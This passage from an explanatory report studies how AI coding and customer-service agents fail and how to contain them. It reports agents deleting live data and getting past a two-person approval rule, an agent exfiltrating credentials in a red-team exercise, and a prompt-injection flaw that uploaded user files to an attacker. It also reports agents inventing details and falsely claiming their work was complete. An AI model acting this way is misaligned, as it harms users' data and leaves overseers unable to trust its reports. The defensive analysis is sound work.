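Four of the five collections contain many cases in which an agent went beyond what people wanted with no attacker involved. Exceeding the user's delegation is the largest category in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' collection, and breaking instructions or constraints is the largest in Al Hasan and Biswas's. Wrong targets and unchecked authority are the most common problems in ROGUE-AI's incidents in the wild. The full registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm.

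This agreement is useful but weaker than it looks. The registry, ROGUE-AI, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues' study all include the Replit deletion, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same event three times. Al Hasan and Biswas provide more independent evidence because their cases come from users' own reports to developers. But they set out to study ordinary use, so the lack of attackers in their data reflects the study's design.

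Different schemes label the Replit case differently, but the remedy may be the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use it as an example of "insufficient control", which describes the user's position, because the user's code freeze didn't hold. The case also fits Al Hasan and Biswas's definition of a constraint violation, which describes what the agent did. Both labels suggest enforcing the freeze in the harness, so a company could safely combine them when choosing a repair.

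The schemes also agree on a case involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that in December 2025, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, taking an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The researchers label this "overextension of delegated authority", and it also fits ROGUE-AI's definition of unchecked authority. Either label would support giving the agent its own, narrower permissions and applying the approval rule to it.

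### Where a label would change the remedy

The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present it as an example of "no timely intervention". They did not assign the other labels in the table, which are possible readings of the published definitions.

| Label | What it emphasises | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) | The deletion took nine seconds | A delay during which someone can reverse a deletion |
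| Wrong target (ROGUE-AI) | The agent was working in staging but deleted live data | Separate identifiers and credentials for staging and live systems |
| Unchecked authority (ROGUE-AI) | The token could do far more than the job it was made for | Narrower tokens, or confirmation by a person |
| Destructive operation (Al Hasan and Biswas) | The agent deleted data without permission | Unclear, because the label describes the harmful act and not what made it possible |

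All four labels describe the event accurately, but a company that recorded only one would probably consider only one kind of repair. It's better to allow several labels and keep a short description of the event so that someone can relabel it later.

Similar wording can also hide opposite problems. Shah and colleagues list "credential misconfiguration" as a root cause, and their example is an agent that failed because it had no access key. At PocketOS, the credential worked but gave the agent too much power. Grouping both under "credential problems" would combine cases where the agent needs more access with cases where it needs less.

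A comparison should also separate cases by who took the harmful step. In 36 of the registry's records, a person acted on what an AI system had produced, and harm occurred in 31 of them. Restricting the system's tools wouldn't have stopped the person from acting, so the remedy in these cases is to check the output before relying on it.

### What pooled cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, while several cases from different companies and products show that it recurs and isn't just one vendor's bug. ROGUE-AI reports 23 wrong-target incidents in real deployments, which show that the retailer's problem recurs across vendors. If coders who label the incidents independently mostly agree, the failure has a recognisable form, and other companies can look for it in their own logs.

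Pooling cases can also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents that each hide an attacker's instruction in the information a tool returns. An agent could pass every test and still delete the wrong customer's record, because none covers the kind of failure in the 92 registry cases that involved no attacker.

Collections can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody has published how many times agents ran or what share of failures people reported. If the 72 incidents in the wild were a tenth of all such incidents, and agents had run 100 million times, the true rate would be about seven per million runs. If they were a thousandth, and agents had run a billion times, the rate would be 72 per million.

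Trends have the same weakness. ROGUE-AI has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies may also have used them far more, or journalists may have started covering such incidents after a few famous cases. Comparing vendors by incident count is no more reliable, since a company that discloses its problems will have more records than one that stays quiet.

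These collections also cannot show how well safeguards work, because a safeguard that prevents harm rarely makes the news. No public collection would have recorded the retailer's near miss if the retailer had not published it.

The retailer can therefore use other companies' cases to justify adding a label for wrong-target deletions to its incident form and testing for them. It has to use its own records to estimate how often they happen.

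## How to turn a lesson into a heuristic and test it

The lesson from the retailer's near miss is that the agent tried to delete the wrong Maria Lopez because it looked her up by name and held a credential for every record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a closely similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

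A lesson explains one event, so a developer who doesn't know about that event needs a general rule and a way to test whether it works.

### The parts of a heuristic

A one-line rule is easy to remember but hard to maintain, because after a year or two people forget which failure prompted it, what its drawbacks are, and whether it's safe to drop. Writing every heuristic in the same seven-part form helps. The retailer's details here are invented.

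| Part | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| When it applies | An agent is about to change, refund or delete something on one customer's account, at that customer's request. |
| What to do | Take the customer number from the login that opened the ticket. Make the database and the payment system reject a command for any other number. |
| Why it should work | The agent no longer chooses the account, so a shared name or a missing search result can't redirect the command. |
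| Cost | About 2,000 of the 50,000 monthly deletion requests arrive by email, without a login, and go to staff. Developers have one more service to maintain. |
| Evidence | One near miss, the 23 wrong-target incidents in ROGUE-AI, and a similar case at Anthropic. No test yet. |
| Sign that it is failing | A customer reports a wrong change, the check rejects more than 1% of requests from logged-in customers, or staff ask for a credential that skips it. |
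| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, harness or login system changes. |

Developers can check the reason behind the rule. For example, if the agent could edit the customer number on the ticket, the rule would fail even if everyone followed it. The sign of failure should be something the retailer already counts, and the retailer should set the threshold before release, while nobody has a stake in the answer. The rule needs a review date because evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

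### Too narrow, too broad and useful

The same lesson could have led to a worse rule, such as "If a name search returns more than one customer, ask for the customer number before deleting." This rule takes little effort to follow, and it would have worked on 14 September if both records had reached the model. But if the harness passed on only one record, the agent had no reason to ask. The rule also doesn't cover refunds, which can go to the wrong customer in the same way.

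Another candidate is "A person must approve everything the support agent does." This rule covers the failure, but it also covers every routine action. Reviewing the 50,000 monthly deletions alone would take about 417 hours of staff time at 30 seconds each. The rule might not prevent the failure either, because a reviewer who sees "Delete Maria Lopez?" would probably approve the wrong deletion.

| Case | Ask when two names match | Approve everything | Take the number from the login |
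|---|---|---|---|
| Both Maria Lopezes reach the model | Stops the wrong deletion | Depends on the reviewer | Stops it |
| The harness drops one of them | Misses it | Depends on the reviewer | Stops it |
| A refund is about to go to the wrong customer | Doesn't apply | Depends on the reviewer | Stops it |
| A logged-in customer makes an ordinary request | Goes through | Waits for a person | Goes through |
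| A customer makes an ordinary request by email | Goes through | Waits for a person | Goes to staff |

A sensible rule can still do damage if its scope is unclear. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and compared their work with and without it. One rule told them to implement exactly what each task asked. Another told them to require an idempotency key for any request that someone might send twice. (The key lets a server recognise a repeat, so that a payment sent twice goes through only once.)

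Three of the agents scored about the same with the file as without it. OpenAI's Codex applied the idempotency rule to parts of the software where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A neutral file of about the same length did no harm, so the content of the rules was probably responsible. Dhuri calls Codex's reading defensible, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the tasks. Each combination also ran only once. Still, a line on when the rule applied and which rule took priority would have taken little effort to add and might have prevented the problem.

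### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic has published enough about approval prompts in Claude Code for readers to follow one heuristic through several revisions. Most of the figures are the company's own and concern a product it sells.

The first rule let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because the typical user is a developer who can judge a command. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic concluded that they paid less attention as they saw more of them.

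A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless and wanted, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests for individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

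A planted mistake is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users refused twice as often, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands, which makes this a weak safeguard.

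Many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Counting such workarounds is a good way to detect a failing heuristic, because people who use them are removing the safeguard.

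Anthropic's next step was a sandbox where the agent can write to the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. The sandbox also takes work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

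Auto mode came next, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over most approvals. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip it. For everything else, a fast filter either allows the action or flags it for a slower check. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

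The classifier caught about 83% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, and missed the other 17%. It also blocked about 0.4% of benign actions in a set of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if they were a random sample. They also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

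### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions and 10 are overeager, the classifier catches about 8 of them and misses about 2. It also stops about 40 of the 9,990 benign actions (0.4%). The result depends heavily on the assumed number of overeager actions.

| Overeager actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Benign actions stopped | Share of stops that were right |
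|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The number of benign actions stopped barely changes, because nearly all actions are benign in every row. The number of overeager actions missed rises in proportion to the number attempted. A developer at the first company would see about 48 false alarms for every real one and might reasonably want to switch the classifier off. At the third company, most alarms would be justified, but the classifier would miss 17 overeager actions. Because the same classifier produces both results, a company needs to estimate how often its own agents overreach before it can judge whether 83% is good enough.

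The fast filter alone misses 6.6% of overeager actions and stops 8.5% of benign ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager, that is less than one miss and about 850 false stops. Adding the slower check removes about 810 of the false stops but lets through about one more overeager action. This is an excellent trade for edits that a developer can undo, but it may not be if the extra miss could delete a live database. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

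In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Knowing the cause still helps, because users can reduce these misses by stating exactly what the agent may delete or overwrite.

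### Replaying past cases

The easiest way to test a new heuristic is to apply it to old records. The retailer's logs contain the customer number for each login and the account that each command targeted, so a simple program can compare them without running the agent. The program should show that the new rule would have rejected the command against account 20817. It should also check the rule against the month's other deletions, because a rule that rejected everything would pass the first test.

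A replay is informative only until the rule intervenes. The log can show that the command would have failed, but not what the agent would have done next, such as asking a sensible question, trying another route or wrongly telling the customer that everything was fine.

The retailer can extend the test to current work by running the check in observe-only mode, where it records what it would have stopped but lets every action continue. The only downside of a false alarm is then the time spent reviewing it. The existing safeguards have to stay on during this period because the new check isn't protecting anyone yet.

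### Trying unseen cases

A rule will usually pass the case that inspired it. The retailer should set aside some cases before anyone drafts the rule, and have someone other than its author test the rule on them. The retailer has few real cases, but it can use published incidents to invent others, such as two orders placed on the same day or a parent and child who share an email address.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, followed this method. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement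 appeared on the unseen attacks, so it wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

That 7% applies only to those attacks, not to ordinary work. The classifier's miss rate was 17% on the 52 overeager actions and 11% on the commands planted for the testers. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of an outside experiment, reports a miss rate of 81% on tasks designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 81% figure would need to be checked against the original experiment, but the spread isn't surprising. A team that quotes a miss rate should say what kind of action it tested.

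### Introducing the fault in a safe copy

When a failure is too rare to wait for, the retailer can recreate the fault in a copy of its system, as in the PocketOS example. It could invent two customers called Maria Lopez and make the harness drop one of them from the search results. It then sends a few hundred deletion requests and counts how many wrong deletions the agent attempts and how many of those the new check stops.

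Dhuri's experiment shows how this can go wrong. As well as ordinary coding tasks, three of the agents were deliberately given chances to break the rules, such as a forbidden route that would finish the job after the permitted route had rejected the request. A gate, an ordinary program with no AI model, was set up to block forbidden requests to a mock service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. A difference of one is too small to show whether the file helped.

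Dhuri had also planned to run both conditions without the gate, but an error in the script left it on each time, so we don't know how often either group would have crossed the line without it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at IBM. An early test of an agent that learns from its own runs found no significant effect, and the team later discovered that a bug had prevented the agent from saving any new lessons.

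A team can catch many such errors by including one command that the check must stop and one that it must allow. If either gives the wrong result, the rest of the test is worthless. The team should also run the same version twice. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs of one agent on 168 tasks, about 32 tasks switched between passing and failing, although the total barely changed. They now treat a difference of fewer than about five tasks in the total as noise.

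### Releasing in stages

A safe copy can't reproduce everything that customers and staff do, so the final test is a limited release. The retailer could apply the new check to a random 10% of tickets for a month and compare them with the rest. Random assignment matters because, if the most cautious support team volunteered to go first, its results would reflect the team as well as the check.

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. It began as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several plans. Version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Releasing in stages limits how many people a serious mistake can affect, but it doesn't by itself create a fair comparison group.

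Anthropic did compare the two modes in real use, by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages could also mislead if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily than in the other.

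The retailer can use a staged release to estimate how many legitimate requests the check blocks, because a 10% sample contains about 5,000 deletion requests a month. A staged release is poor at measuring rare failures, though. Only five requests in 50,000 involved a shared name, so the sample would contain one such request every two months on average. A month without a wrong deletion would be almost no evidence that the check works, so the retailer has to estimate misses from the planted faults.

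### What to count

Each test should report three numbers:

- **Misses:** the harmful actions that got through, as a share of all harmful actions attempted.
- **False stops:** the benign actions that the rule blocked, as a share of all benign actions attempted. The share of tasks with at least one false stop is just as important.
- **Completed tasks:** the tasks that ended with the right result and no violation along the way, as a share of all tasks.

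A low rate of false stops per action can add up to a high rate per task. If each action has a 0.4% chance of a false stop and the stops are independent, a task with 100 benign actions has about a 33% chance of at least one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) counts errors per task when it compares two classifiers that decide which permissions a task needs. The classifier based on the language model RoBERTa removed a necessary permission from 21% of tasks, and the one based on Claude Haiku did so for 11%. But the RoBERTa classifier was less likely to grant permissions that a task didn't need, so neither is better for every purpose.

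The harm from a false stop depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once, but it stops for a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A count of blocks doesn't separate correct stops from false ones. For example, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. It presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure can't support either claim.

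### Why stopping a bad action may not finish the job

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to complete a task safely after their unsafe actions are blocked. The study covered 2,970 runs of two fairly small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. Some of the agents had a verifier, a second step in which the same model checked each proposed action and sent back any that broke the rules.

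The verifier blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, the agents rarely found an acceptable way to continue. The extra checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

The agents did no better without a verifier. In the retail tasks, the larger model completed 21.2% of tasks without one, none of them safely. With a verifier that knew the company's rules, it completed 21.5%, and 0.6% safely. Blocking didn't make a poor agent safe, but the study doesn't show that it ruined tasks that would otherwise have ended well.

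The 94% should also be read with caution, because a later audit of the logs found violations in nearly all the larger model's successful retail runs. In most runs with violations, the model had made up information. For example, one agent passed an identity check with an invented name and postcode. The verifier had therefore approved many actions that the audit counted as unsafe.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives this finding its lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single study that needs independent replication. Larger models may recover better. The retailer can adopt the measure without relying on the numbers. It should count a deletion request as complete only if the right account is gone, no other account has changed, and the customer got an accurate reply. In the near miss of 14 September, the database blocked the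 wrong deletion, but the agent told the customer it had deleted her account.

### AutoSpec: revising rules from labelled actions

Writing and revising rules by hand takes time, and several research groups have tried to automate it. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written rules and a set of recorded agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. It builds its rules from yes-or-no conditions, such as "this command deletes files" or "this file is temporary".

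AutoSpec first applies the current rules to the recorded runs and collects the mistakes. An unsafe run that got through suggests a rule is too narrow, and a safe run that was flagged suggests one is too broad. A logic program then searches for the smallest set of conditions that separates the two kinds of mistake. AutoSpec uses these conditions to generate possible edits to the rules, tests each edit on the recorded runs, keeps the best and repeats.

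Suppose a rule blocks all file deletion. If it raises false alarms over temporary files, AutoSpec can add an exception for them. If it then misses deletions made with a different command, AutoSpec can add that command. A person can read and correct the resulting rule, which they can't do with most classifiers.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. In the code test, the experts' rules produced 31 false alarms and one miss, while AutoSpec's revision produced two false alarms and no misses. In the robot test, the experts' rules produced no false alarms but 35 misses, while AutoSpec's revision produced four false alarms and three misses.

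The robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the robot dataset, so they probably include cases that shaped the rules, although Ma and colleagues describe these results as coming from cases held back from the revision. A separate test, in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was then tested on the other 30%, is a better guide. On unseen code, the rules raised no false alarms and missed about one unsafe run in 12. On unseen robot tasks, one alarm in five was false and the rules missed one unsafe run in nine. That performance is still useful, though the test sets were small.

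Getting reliable labels is a bigger obstacle to using AutoSpec at work. Ma and colleagues labelled their runs by hand, and suggest that a deployed system could learn from users who approve or reject an agent's actions. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If AutoSpec treated those approvals as correct labels, it would add exceptions for actions it should block. A company would need trained reviewers to label at least the risky cases.

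AutoSpec is also limited to the conditions its developers have supplied, which numbered 16 to 24 in each test. It could not have found the retailer's rule unless someone had written a condition for "the account number differs from the login". Ma and colleagues tested the revised rules on recorded runs, which can't show whether agents would have finished their tasks under those rules.

### Guidelines that agents write for themselves

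Jayaram and colleagues at IBM automated the earlier step of extracting lessons. After each run, the model that powers the agent writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. The benchmark's scoring determines whether the run succeeded, so a false claim of success by the agent doesn't count. The system then merges lessons that mean the same thing into guidelines and records how many lessons support each one. In later tasks, the agent receives either all the guidelines or a selection.

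They tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email, payments and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. The share of tasks completed rose from 79.8% to 89.3% with all 191 guidelines, but only to 82.7% with a summary of 12, the kind a person might prefer to read. Most of the benefit seems to have come from specific lessons that had appeared only once.

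More guidelines weren't better for every model. A weaker one, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but to 55.4% with a selection of about 29. Another, GLM-5, scored 87.5% with or without guidelines. The reported gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had no separate tasks left for choosing among configurations and compared them on the test tasks. A team that adds rules to an agent's instructions should therefore test the number of rules as well as their content, and repeat the test when it changes the model.

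IBM has put the system into its products. In one example, an agent submitted an expense claim twice because the receipt was in the wrong file format. When an agent later handled another employee's claim, a guideline from that run led it to convert the receipt first and submit once. This is only one example, but submitting a claim twice risks a duplicate payment, so a lesson about doing a job properly can also make an agent safer. The benchmark measured task completion, not harm.

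A guideline can be wrong even when many runs support it. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the real limit was five. When the first page contained five items, the agent concluded that there were no more and failed a task it had previously passed. A person fixed the guideline by telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until it received an empty page.

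The support count couldn't have revealed this error, because it measures how often agents drew a lesson, not whether the lesson was right. The system also can't detect when a guideline has become outdated. Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't let such a system run unattended without some signal of correctness or age. The retailer's form covers both, with a sign that the heuristic is failing and a review date, but someone still has to check them.

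## Which heuristics deployment experience supports

The retailer wrote its rule about customer numbers after one near miss. Other organisations have run more agents for longer, and their reports support eight heuristics to different degrees. Some are based on failures at several companies, and others mainly on one company's account of its own products.

### The deployments behind the heuristics

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude describes two ways to limit the damage an agent can do: supervising what it does and restricting what it can reach. It compares three products that combine these methods differently.

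| Product | Typical user | Isolation | What the agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Anyone | A temporary container (an isolated space for running programs) on Anthropic's servers | The container's contents |
| Claude Code | A developer who can read commands | A sandbox on the developer's computer | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | An office worker | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system | The folders the user has shared |

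In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, Claude ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The second phase used newer models and better tools, added shops in New York and London, and largely ended the loss-making weeks (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Anthropic made many changes at once, so it is unclear what effect each one had.

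The agent did worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists bargained with it in late 2025. It gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000, according to *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a reporter's account in Hebrew published by Globes.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm where agents make the business decisions. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection and that agents do best when the business is simple (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

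The other deployment outside ordinary coding work is AURA, which Disney uses to find out why recommendations on two streaming services fail viewers. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes agents that read viewing records, sort the failures into categories and propose changes to the recommendation code. One run covered 96,801 sessions on the first service, and another covered 101,594 on the second.

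### Enforce hard limits in software outside the model

A limit in ordinary software can prevent a model from taking an action, while an instruction in a prompt only makes the action less likely. PocketOS and Replit's customer both lost data while relying on written instructions. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common breakdown was an agent violating a constraint the developer had stated (38%). The model that labelled the sessions attributed nearly three-quarters of these violations to a failure to follow instructions. That share is approximate, because two people who labelled causes separately agreed only 65% of the time.

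In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outgoing traffic, would have stopped the leak however the model interpreted the request.

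Adding a second model to supervise an agent doesn't create a hard limit. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shop agent an AI manager, partly to stop it from handing out discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full sale price on each. The manager ran on the same model as the shop agent and had many of the same weaknesses. Checkout software that blocks sales below cost would be a hard limit because customers can't talk it into an exception, though refunds would need a separate limit.

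Software can enforce only rules that people can state exactly. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data wanted a minimal change to one database column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. No simple program can decide whether a change is minimal. A limit can also take effect too late. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

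Hard limits can also make a product less reliable. Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes still runs inside it.

The evidence for this heuristic is strong because the failures come from several companies and the mechanism is simple. It is strongest for actions like deleting data or spending money, where a program can recognise exactly what to block.

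### Issue narrow, short-lived credentials

Cowork keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token for one session. If something goes wrong, revoking that token leaves the user's access intact.

A narrow credential has to restrict what the agent can do with a service as well as which services it can contact. Anthropic learned this when outsiders reported a flaw in Cowork. The product's traffic filter allowed contact with Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work, but nothing checked whose account the agent was using there. Hidden instructions in a file could therefore make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

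Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a service gives access to all its functions. Its fix rejects any request without the session's own token. The retailer could have the same problem if it lets its agent contact an email provider to read tickets, because that connection might also let the agent send and delete mail.

Permissions can be narrow in other ways. AURA's agents can read Disney's viewing data but can't change it. Cowork lets users share a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them. That would prevent the agent from wrongly deleting a file, but it could still replace everything in one.

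Giving credentials a short lifetime addresses a different problem, which is that people forget about them. If the PocketOS token had expired when the job it was made for was finished, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. But expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential while it's valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that lasted one minute would have allowed it.

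Someone has to build and run the system that issues these credentials, and a long task may stop halfway if its token expires. Permissions that are too narrow also block legitimate work, as the permission classifiers described earlier did. Some services don't offer narrow enough tokens, which was part of the problem at Railway.

It is also unclear whether an agent should have its own identity and permissions or inherit the user's. Anthropic is undecided and suggests a mixture. In the Kiro incident at Amazon, the agent acted with an engineer's elevated access, which shows the danger of inheriting permissions.

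Failures at several companies support giving agents narrow permissions. The case for short-lived tokens rests on Anthropic's account, which describes a design but doesn't compare it with longer-lived tokens.

### Separate test from live systems and keep backups out of reach

An agent that works on a copy can make mistakes without harming customers. At Disney, AURA's code-writing agents work in a copy of the code, and an engineer reviews each change before it reaches the live service.

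The separation also shows whether a plausible repair works. AURA found that the most common problem on one service was recommending the wrong genres, and proposed two changes to fix it. Kim and colleagues tested both on recorded sessions, including the 1,911 in which AURA had found the problem. Neither change improved recommendations in those 1,911 sessions, and overall results stayed within 0.1% of the existing system's. Disney learned this without using up a live experiment or exposing viewers to the changes.

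A copy costs money to maintain, and it doesn't replace a limited release. Kim and colleagues cite work at Netflix in which large improvements in offline tests didn't carry over to real use.

Separating a test environment from a live system fails when something still connects them. At PocketOS the connection was a token, and in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations it was live internet access. A team can look for such connections by listing every credential and network route available in the test environment and trying each one against the live system with a harmless request.

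Backups limit the damage after every other safeguard has failed, but only if the agent can't use its credentials to delete them. The retailer could keep a daily copy with a second provider, under an account that no agent uses. This would take extra storage and create another copy of personal data to protect. Orders placed since the last copy would still be lost.

The evidence for protecting backups comes mainly from PocketOS, where visible backups seemed to disappear along with the data. This is one case, but it is well documented and has an obvious mechanism, which is enough to justify such an easy precaution. The evidence for separating test and live environments is broader, but Kim and colleagues don't compare AURA with an agent that could change the live service directly.

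### Reserve human approval for consequential actions the reviewer can judge

Approval prompts in Claude Code lost much of their value because users saw so many. Showing fewer prompts helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad request. In Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and its AI manager were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A reviewer who had never heard of the law might well have approved the contract.

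Anthropic also concludes that an agent's isolation should match the user's ability to supervise it. Claude Code can ask developers to approve commands, but most office workers can't tell what a command will do, so Cowork relies on a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. Treating both groups alike would either slow developers down for little benefit or leave office workers approving commands they don't understand.

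The test for whether an action is consequential should include its effects on outsiders. At the Stockholm café, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, which mostly cost the café money. But it also sent suppliers repeated emails marked "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and sent the police an application for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), a software developer, argues that a person should approve outgoing actions that affect people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. An approval rule based only on the size of a purchase would miss such actions.

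The Wall Street Journal's trial shows the same weakness. At first a person approved every order, and later the agent could make purchases of up to $80 without approval. But a check on purchases couldn't stop the agent from setting its prices to zero.

AURA is a better model for the review itself. A named engineer is responsible for each change that ships, and each finding comes with the session records behind it, so the engineer can check those records instead of relying on the agent's summary. Rejecting a proposal is a normal outcome. Reviewing this way takes skilled people's time, and work waits until they are free.

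There is good evidence that people miss bad actions when they face many approval prompts, but weaker evidence that a few well-chosen approvals catch more harm, because it comes mostly from individual examples.

### Check claims of completion against the system's actual state

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from coding agents against records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. Unsupported claims may still be true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be lower than 37%.

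In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would exist when the system needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables. In another set of cases, a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

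Asking an agent to check its own work isn't enough. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a benchmark study of models and harnesses, 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents couldn't see the test they had to pass, so each had to devise its own. One agent reduced its count of mismatches to zero by comparing two different frames of video.

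Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial or complete failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a team with little time should check claims of success first.

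*StateAct* (2026) describes a separate checker for agents that operate a computer. The checker sees the original task and the state of the machine, but none of the agent's messages, so the agent's account can't influence it. The checker can't edit anything. It has to find the file or record the task named, because evidence in a side file the agent created doesn't count. If the check fails, the agent has up to three rounds to fix the problem.

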